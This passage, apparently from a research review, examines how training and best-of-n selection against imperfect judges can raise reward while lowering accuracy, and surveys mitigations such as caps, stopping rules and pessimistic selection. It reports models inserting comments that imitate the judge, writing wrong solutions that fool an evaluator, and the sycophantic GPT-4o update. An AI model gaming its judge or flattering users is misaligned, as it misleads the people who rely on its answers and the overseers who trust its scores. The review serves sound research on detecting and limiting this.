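Several studies from 2026 measured reward and accuracy throughout training, using a model or program as the judge. They come closer to showing a turning point than a comparison of one model before and after training does.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, described earlier for its use of a critic, trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model that could solve about two-thirds of the problems. Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Training on the answer key instead reached 77.3%.

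The judge's verdicts also became less related to the truth as training went on. This resembles the example with normal distributions in which approval varies more among false answers. There, the average approval advantage of true answers shrinks among the trained model's answers until accuracy starts to fall.

But the model also learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, so the fall didn't come only from ordinary wrong answers with unusually high scores. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Someone who scored a few hundred answers from the original model would probably have seen little of this, because such comments were rare before training made them common.

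In another experiment, the judge was shown two solutions at once. Training then exploited the judge even faster, because it preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Pairwise comparison is the usual way to collect human preferences, so this result is worth testing with people.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar rise and fall in accuracy when a model's reward came from its own answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that got a "yes" from the evaluator. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

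*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes three possible outcomes of training with an imperfect judge. In a delay, training takes longer but reaches about the same true performance as it would with a perfect checker. In a plateau, true performance rises but levels off too low. Further training makes the answers worse only in a collapse.

The reward curve alone may not show whether answers are becoming truer or only better liked. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training against a fixed checker and derive conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. They also show that the information available during such training is generally not enough to detect the errors the checker accepts. Someone has to check correctness separately, at least for some answers.

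These studies show that training for approval can first raise accuracy and then lower it within a single run. They don't show how soon accuracy would start to fall if people were the judges. A person would probably notice a solution that imitated its own examiner, but might miss a subtler trick for as long as the model judges did.

### When agreement is better liked than correction

The studies of single tasks do not show how often a reward favours the false answer from the start. The best evidence comes from Shapira and colleagues, who found, as described earlier, that on about a third of prompts, agreeing with a user's mistake scored higher on average than correcting it.

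Three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters gave similar figures, so the larger ones were no less prone to reward agreement. The figure was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested a wrong answer.

They then tested whether the gap in mean scores predicts the effect of selection. They divided the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher mean score, and applied best-of-n to fresh answers from a different model. Drawing more answers made the selected answer more likely to endorse the user's mistake on prompts where agreement had the higher mean, and less likely to on the others.

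True answers tended to score better on one set of prompts but not on the other, and selection strengthened whichever tendency was already there. This is different from a case where true answers score better on average but the highest-scoring answers are false. If that had happened often, best-of-n should eventually have increased agreement even on the prompts where true answers had the edge. It didn't over the range the researchers tested, though averaging over many prompts could hide a few reversals.

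The split also means that overall accuracy can improve while some users get worse answers. Suppose selection cuts false agreement from 40% to 20% on two-thirds of the prompts and raises it from 40% to 70% on the rest. The overall rate falls from 40% to about 37%, so a developer who looks only at that rate will see a modest improvement.

The conditions may still exist for agreeing answers to get the top scores even when true answers score slightly higher on average. Shapira and colleagues plotted the scores for three randomly chosen prompts and found different amounts of skew. Three prompts are too few to show how often agreeing answers have the longer upper tail, but the researchers' data include 128 scores per prompt and could be used to look for this pattern.

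The study also compared a model trained with reinforcement learning with the version it started from. The trained model agreed with users' mistakes more often overall, even though corrections had the higher mean score on most prompts. It was an existing public release, so its training reward may have differed from the three reward models in the study. The change on each prompt also depends on how often the original model agreed with the mistake, as in the ideal formula, so the number of prompts that favor corrections can't by itself predict the overall change.

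Raters may reward agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder or because they hold the same belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the second reason matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, so they expect ratings from users to produce more agreement with mistakes than ratings from independent workers. They haven't tested this, but the prediction would apply to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot.

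### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of approval misleading the developer of a widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had judged this behaviour unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

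The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of model behaviour before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

In its early assessment, OpenAI named several possible causes. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

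The theory of KL-regularised training suggests one way this could happen. If the score is a weighted sum of several signals, each signal's effect depends on its weight multiplied by the strength of optimisation. Two changes that each give a little more weight to pleasing the user could be harmless alone but pass the turning point together. OpenAI hasn't published the weights or scores needed to check this.

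The case shows that a test of approval can't reliably detect a problem caused by optimising for approval. The trial users' ratings probably shared many biases with the new training signal, so a favourable trial was weak evidence that the training had worked as intended.

We can learn almost nothing from OpenAI's sycophantic update about whether the highest-rated answers differ from what the averages suggest. The simplest explanation is that users liked agreeable answers better on average, in which case even mild training would have pushed the model in the wrong direction. Honest answers may instead have had the higher average rating, while a small number of flattering ones got the very highest. Distinguishing these explanations would require a sample of the earlier model's answers to the same prompts, with a rating and a judgement of accuracy for each. A sycophantic answer may also be bad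 advice without containing a false statement, for example if it encourages someone to act on an impulse. OpenAI published no figures on whether the update made factual answers less accurate.

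## How can the turning point be found and the damage limited?

A developer who distrusts the top scores can limit how far selection goes, give those scores less weight, or change the scores. The first two methods can stop selection from destroying the slight advantage true answers have, but they can't add information that the scores lack.

### Checking the top of the ranking

The most direct way to find the turning point is to check whether high-scoring answers are true. Gui and colleagues used their comparison of the top four answers with all 32 as an audit. For each task and reward model, they split the prompts in half. If the top four were less accurate than the full pool on one half, they capped $n$ at the value from 1 to 32 that gave the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise they left $n$ at 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half, so a cap that looked good only by luck would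 show no gain.

Over all 65 combinations of task and reward model, the cap gained an average of 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32, because most combinations had no problem to correct. In the six where many of the highest-ranked answers were false, it gained an average of 9.2 points. More than four-fifths of that gain came from four reward models whose best cap was a single draw, which means not using the reward model at all. The other two, Eurus and Skywork, slightly favored true answers in pairwise comparisons. They gained 5.9 and 3.9 points, though the evidence for Skywork's gain is weak.

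Simple pairwise accuracy would have flagged the risky cases almost as well as the audit. When Gui and colleagues compared a case where a cap helped with one where it didn't, the audit rated the first as riskier 98% of the time, and pairwise accuracy did so 97% of the time. In these data, the reward models with bad top scores were also bad at ranking pairs. Unlike pairwise accuracy, the audit also shows which values of $n$ are dangerous.

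Someone has to mark the answers as true or false. The public data had about 16,000 marked answers per task, but a developer could mark only the top-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. With 800 answers from each group, a deficit of five percentage points in the top group's share of true answers would be two standard errors from zero, assuming about half the answers are true and the marks are independent.

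The audit applies only to values of $n$ up to the pool size and to the mix of answers tested. A single cap for a whole task will be too high for some questions and too low for others.

### Guessing where to stop from the scores alone

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no marks and is applied to each question separately. After at least 32 draws, the rule fits two normal curves to the scores and takes the curve with the higher mean to represent the true answers. If the other curve has the wider spread, the rule computes the crossover $n^*$ from the two means and spreads. Once the number of draws has reached $n^*$, it stops and returns the highest-scoring answer so far.

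The table shows the effect on the earlier problem sets with a planned 8,192 draws. The subset contains the problems where extra sampling eventually did harm.

| Reward model | Subset, no rule | Subset, with rule | All, no rule | All, with rule | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7% | 7.9% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 28% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 17.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 21% |
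| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 8.6% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 5.7% | 11.6% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32% |

The rule saves a good deal of computation with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it protects the vulnerable problems less well. Between 256 and 8,192 draws, accuracy on those problems fell by 8 to 13 points, and the rule recovered only a quarter to a half of that. Stopping every problem at 256 draws would have avoided the whole fall, but it would have lowered accuracy over all problems by 1 to 3 points.

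When false answers are better liked on average, the rule labels them as the true ones. Suppose true answers average 0.3 lower and the spreads are 1 and 1.2, as in two of the earlier examples. If false answers have the wider spread, every extra draw lowers accuracy, but the rule never stops, because it labels the higher, wider curve as the true answers and more draws would help if that were correct. If true answers have the wider spread, accuracy would eventually recover, but the rule labels their lower, wider curve as the false answers, estimates $n^*$ at 3 and stops at the 32-draw minimum, before most of the recovery.

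The combination that makes the rule stop too soon occurred on only 1.4% of the problems Yano and colleagues tested. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the two means cuts this to 0.4% and still lets the rule act on most of the problems where it should help. Mistaking false answers for true ones would be more common on prompts like those of Shapira and colleagues, where the user was wrong.

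A more basic difficulty is that a small truth edge makes the two groups of scores hard to tell apart. Two equally common groups with normal scores and the same spread form a single hump until their means are two standard deviations apart. With an edge of 0.3, the groups overlap almost completely, so a fit to a few dozen scores will mostly reflect chance, and so will the $n^*$ computed from it.

### Softer selection

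A developer can draw many answers and choose among them less greedily instead of stopping early. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ answers and returns each with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its score. The choice is random when $\lambda=0$ and approaches ordinary best-of-n as $\lambda$ grows. If $\lambda$ stays fixed and $n$ grows, the method approaches the ideal distribution of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, and so shares its flaw of too strongly favouring answers with a very large lead in score.

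Converting the scores to quantiles first removes much of this weakness. In the crowd-pleaser example, half the answers are true and score 1, but one in a hundred of the false answers scores 3. Exponential weighting of the raw scores then gives at most 71% true answers. Exponential weighting of the quantiles gives up to 95%, because a crowd-pleaser gets extra weight only for the few places it gains in the ranking.

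Khalaf and colleagues approximate this quantile weighting with a method called Best-of-Poisson. It is ordinary best-of-n with a random number of draws, equal to one plus a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. When scores are uniform, its KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score. In the crowd-pleaser example, its share of true answers peaks at 95% with an average of just under nine draws, slightly below the 96% from best-of-seven. It is therefore more useful for imitating a trained model with little compute than as a better defence.

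All these methods still need a setting, and Khalaf and colleagues designed an algorithm called HedgeTune to find it. HedgeTune takes a sample of answers with both an approval score and a mark for true quality, converts the scores to quantiles, and looks for the setting at which slightly stronger selection would neither help nor hurt. For best-of-n, with $Q(u)$ as the share of true answers at quantile $u$, it solves

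$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The factor $1+n\ln u$ is positive above the quantile $e^{-1/n}$ and negative below it, so a slight increase in $n$ shifts winners from below that quantile to above it. At the turning point, the true answers gained above the quantile equal those lost below it. In the crowd-pleaser example, the turning point comes at about seven draws, where the quantile is the 87th percentile.

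HedgeTune assumes that the curve turns only once. In the earlier example with a few excellent true answers, the curve turns twice, so the equation has more than one solution and the algorithm may return the wrong one.

To test the approach, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. They made the score exact except at the top, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when only the top 5% of scores were wrong in this way, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% higher average quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onward. They also trained very small reward models on the judgments of a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Careful tuning of $\lambda$ again avoided the fall in quality, and when a reward model's scores ran opposite to quality throughout, the best setting was $\lambda=0$. The larger reward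 model supplied the "true" quality in that experiment, so the results don't show whether the answers became truer.

Gui and colleagues tried soft selection by rank on the public data with marked answers. When tuned on half the prompts, it gained 0.7 points across all 65 combinations and 9.2 points in the six bad ones, nearly the same gains as the hard cap.

### Penalising large multiples

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) replaces the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which reacts much more strongly to rare, extreme answers. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, while chi-squared divergence averages that multiple itself, apart from constants. In the heavy-tailed construction from the section on reinforcement learning, the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, but the average multiple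 is about a million.

Limiting the average multiple also limits the damage from errors in the score. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the original model's answers. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error on the new model's answers is at most $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the average multiple. If the average multiple is 4, the average absolute error can't exceed $2\varepsilon$. A limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee, as the heavy-tailed construction shows.

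With the chi-squared penalty, the ideal distribution is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s(y)-\tau}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is now the weight of the chi-squared penalty, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's weight grows in proportion to its score above the threshold, not exponentially.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, inference-time pessimism, approximates this distribution without any training. It draws $n$ answers and uses their scores to estimate $\tau$. It then draws a second batch, goes through it in order, and accepts an answer scoring $s$ with probability $(s-\tau)/(s_{\max}-\tau)$, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. It returns the first answer it accepts, or one more random draw if it accepts none.

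In the crowd-pleaser example, a penalty weight of about 0.5 sets the threshold at zero. The ordinary false answers then disappear, crowd-pleasers rise from 0.5% to 3% of the output, and the other 97% of answers are true.

This method has a useful property when the truth edge is small. If the penalty is strong enough that no answer gets zero weight, the formula implies that the share of true answers is exactly

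$$p+\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}.$$

The formula doesn't include the spreads or tails, so any positive average edge raises the share of true answers. But the guaranteed gain is small, because the formula holds only while $\beta$ is at least the distance from the average score to the lowest one. If that distance is 3, half the answers are true and the edge is 0.3, the share rises from 50% to at most 52.5%. With a smaller $\beta$, the penalty is weaker, so the selection begins to discard low-scoring answers and the shape of the score distribution matters again. In the normal example with spreads of 1 and 1.2, the share of true answers peaks near 54.5% as $\beta$ shrinks, then falls.

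Huang and colleagues prove that with the best $\beta$, the shortfall from a good comparison model shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, a rate that no method can improve on in general. For best-of-n, even with the best $n$, the shortfall can shrink as slowly as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Extra draws may lower the performance of pessimistic selection, but not below a fixed floor. In their experiments on school mathematics with the OASST reward model, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but levelled off under pessimistic selection.

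Sriraman and Block argue that this makes best-of-n look worse than it is. When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is already optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors. They also point out that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, tuned best-of-n mostly gave better results or needed fewer samples, although pessimism reached higher peaks in several cases. When the goal is truth, then, the main benefit of pessimism is that a careless choice of $n$ does less harm. The right $\beta$ depends on how large the score errors are and how well the original model covers good answers, and developers rarely know either.

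### How much can new weights gain?

Sriraman and Block propose an even simpler rule, which draws $n$ answers and returns one at random from the top $n/M$ by score. With $M=10$, the system chooses among the top tenth. Drawing more answers only locates the start of the top tenth more precisely and doesn't push the choice further into the extreme tail. The paper supports this rule with proofs, not experiments.

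When $n$ is large, no rule that favours higher scores can beat choosing at random from a top fraction of the right size. Any rule that never gives an answer less weight as its quantile rises is equivalent to a mixture of such choices, from the top half, the top tenth, the top hundredth and so on. Its share of true answers is an average of the shares those choices give, so it can't exceed the best of them. This covers best-of-n, exponential weights and pessimism.

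The table shows the share of true answers that each rule achieves at its best setting in the two main examples. Both examples start with half the answers true.

| Rule | Crowd-pleaser example | Normal scores, spreads 1 and 1.2, edge 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights on raw scores | 71% | 52.6% |
| Best-of-n | 96% | 54.5% |
| Chi-squared pessimism | 97% | 54.5% |
| Random choice from the top half | 99% | 55.4% |

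In the normal example, the best possible cut-off gives a true answer 55.5% of the time, only one percentage point more often than drawing four answers and taking the highest-scoring one. Weighting matters more when a few false answers have a large lead in score. Random choice also depends on choosing the right $M$. In the normal example, only 52% of answers in the top-scoring tenth are true, and 43% in the top sixty-fourth, however many answers the developer draws.

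### Adapting to each question

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use a different mix of exponential and linear weights for each question. They scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and take the top $\sqrt{n}$ answers. They then measure how much closer these answers lie to the maximum score than the next answer down does, averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the distances. This number, the Hill estimate $\hat\kappa$, sets

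$$\alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0},\qquad \text{weight}=\bigl(1+(\alpha-1)\lambda s\bigr)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is a constant that the developer chooses. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the weight becomes exponential, and at $\alpha=2$ it is linear. For $\lambda s=3$, the weight is about 20 at $\alpha=1$, 6.25 at $\alpha=1.5$ and 4 at $\alpha=2$. When high scores are rare, the rule selects aggressively in order to find them. When many answers crowd near the maximum, it becomes cautious.

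Hsu and colleagues tested this with three small answering models, four reward models and up to 1,024 draws on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy typically rose and then fell under best-of-n, and levelled off early under pessimism. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than pessimism and avoided the fall. They present the main results as curves and give no average gain to compare with those of the audit or the stopping rule.

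They also list several weaknesses: the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 draws, the constants need validation data, and scores with several humps can distort the estimate. The last problem could be common, since the scores of true and false answers form two humps whenever the reward model separates them well.

You also can't tell from the shape of the scores whether the top answers are true. Gui and colleagues tested how well a different measure, the spread of scores near the top, identified the cases where a cap would help. It ranked the riskier case higher only 36% of the time, worse than guessing. This result gives little reason to trust the shape of the scores as a warning, though it doesn't test Best-of-Tails directly.

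### Changing the scores

The simplest change is a ceiling on the score. In best-of-n this matters only if it makes answers tie, but in reinforcement learning it limits how much a large lead counts. If every score above 1 becomes 1 in the crowd-pleaser example, strong optimisation ends with 99% true answers instead of almost none. In the normal example, the same ceiling gives 54.5% true answers. With a ceiling and a very weak KL penalty, the ideal model picks at random from the answers that reach the ceiling, which is another form of Sriraman and Block's rule. It therefore fails in the same way, leaving the bad tail in place if the ceiling is too high and making good and bad answers tie if it is too low.

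Yu and colleagues propose a penalty they call caution. They train a small model to make predictions about typical answers, and use its errors on a new answer as a sign that the answer is unusual. They then subtract a multiple of that error from the approval score, which lowers the rank of answers the reward model probably can't judge well. They report that this substantially reduced the harm from extra sampling. The method needs examples of typical answers, but no one has to label answers as true or false.

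Penalizing unusual answers should work best against strange text that happens to score highly. It does little against confident mistakes in a familiar style, like the polished wrong programs in Gui and colleagues' data. On a hard question, the correct answer may be the unusual one, and the penalty would then lower its score.

Shapira and colleagues derive a narrower penalty for answers that agree with a user's mistake. The aim is to stop training from making such agreement more common while changing the trained model as little as possible. If $M_A$ and $M_C$ are the averages of $e^{\lambda s}$ among the original model's agreeing and correcting answers, the smallest deduction that cancels an increase is

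$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{M_A}{M_C}\right).$$

The trainer subtracts this amount from the score of every agreeing answer to that question. If training would already reduce agreement, the deduction is zero.

Suppose the false answers in the crowd-pleaser example are the ones that agree with the user. At $\lambda=3$, training cuts the share of true answers from 50% to 20%, and a deduction of 0.47 restores it to 50%. But the deduction is the same for every false answer, so it doesn't change the mix of false answers that training produces. The model is wrong as often as it was before training, but 99% of its false answers are now crowd-pleasers, up from 1%.

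The agreement penalty exists so far only as a derivation. To use it, a trainer would have to recognise agreement and know that the user was wrong. If the penalty were applied to every question, it would also stop the model from learning to agree more often with users who are right. Trainers can avoid this by writing prompts that contain deliberate errors and applying the penalty only to those, but what the model learns from them may not carry over to other errors.

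### When nobody can check the truth

A rule that uses only the scores needs an assumption from outside them to favour true answers. If the labels "true" and "false" were swapped on every answer to a question and the scores stayed the same, the rule would make the same choices, so if 55% of its answers had been true, 45% would be true after the swap. The two-curve stopping rule assumes that true answers score higher on average. Pessimism assumes that the scores are roughly right on ordinary answers, and caution assumes that they are least reliable on unusual ones. These assumptions may be reasonable, but running the rules can't confirm them.

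The audit and HedgeTune replace the assumption with evidence, so someone must establish the truth for at least a sample of answers. For many questions in medicine or history this is slow and expensive but possible. A specialist could mark several hundred answers, though nobody could mark them all. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger model as the judge, which helps only if that model makes different mistakes. If both models miss the same polished errors, the audit won't reveal them among the highest-scoring answers.

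When even experts can't settle the answer, a developer might reuse a cap chosen on questions that have an answer key. The results for Eurus show that this is risky, since changing only the answering model reversed the effect on a single programming task. A low cap is still a sensible precaution for these questions, because weak selection keeps the share of true answers close to the original model's.

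A cap can preserve a small edge but can't enlarge it. In the normal example with an edge of 0.3, at most 57% of the answers at any given score are true, so no method that uses only the score can do better, even with exact knowledge of both score distributions. With an edge of 1, the limit would be 79%. If false answers varied no more than true ones, the share of true answers could get arbitrarily close to 100%.

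Changes of that size have to come from improving what the judge knows. Khan and colleagues gave their judges verified quotations and an opposing debater, and Liang and colleagues let raters learn whether the product met the shopper's needs. The developer does not need to know the right answer in advance for either change, but the judge needs evidence it can check or an outcome that eventually becomes visible. Better-informed judges will also give their highest scores to different answers, so a cap chosen for the old scores may be too strict or too loose for the new ones.
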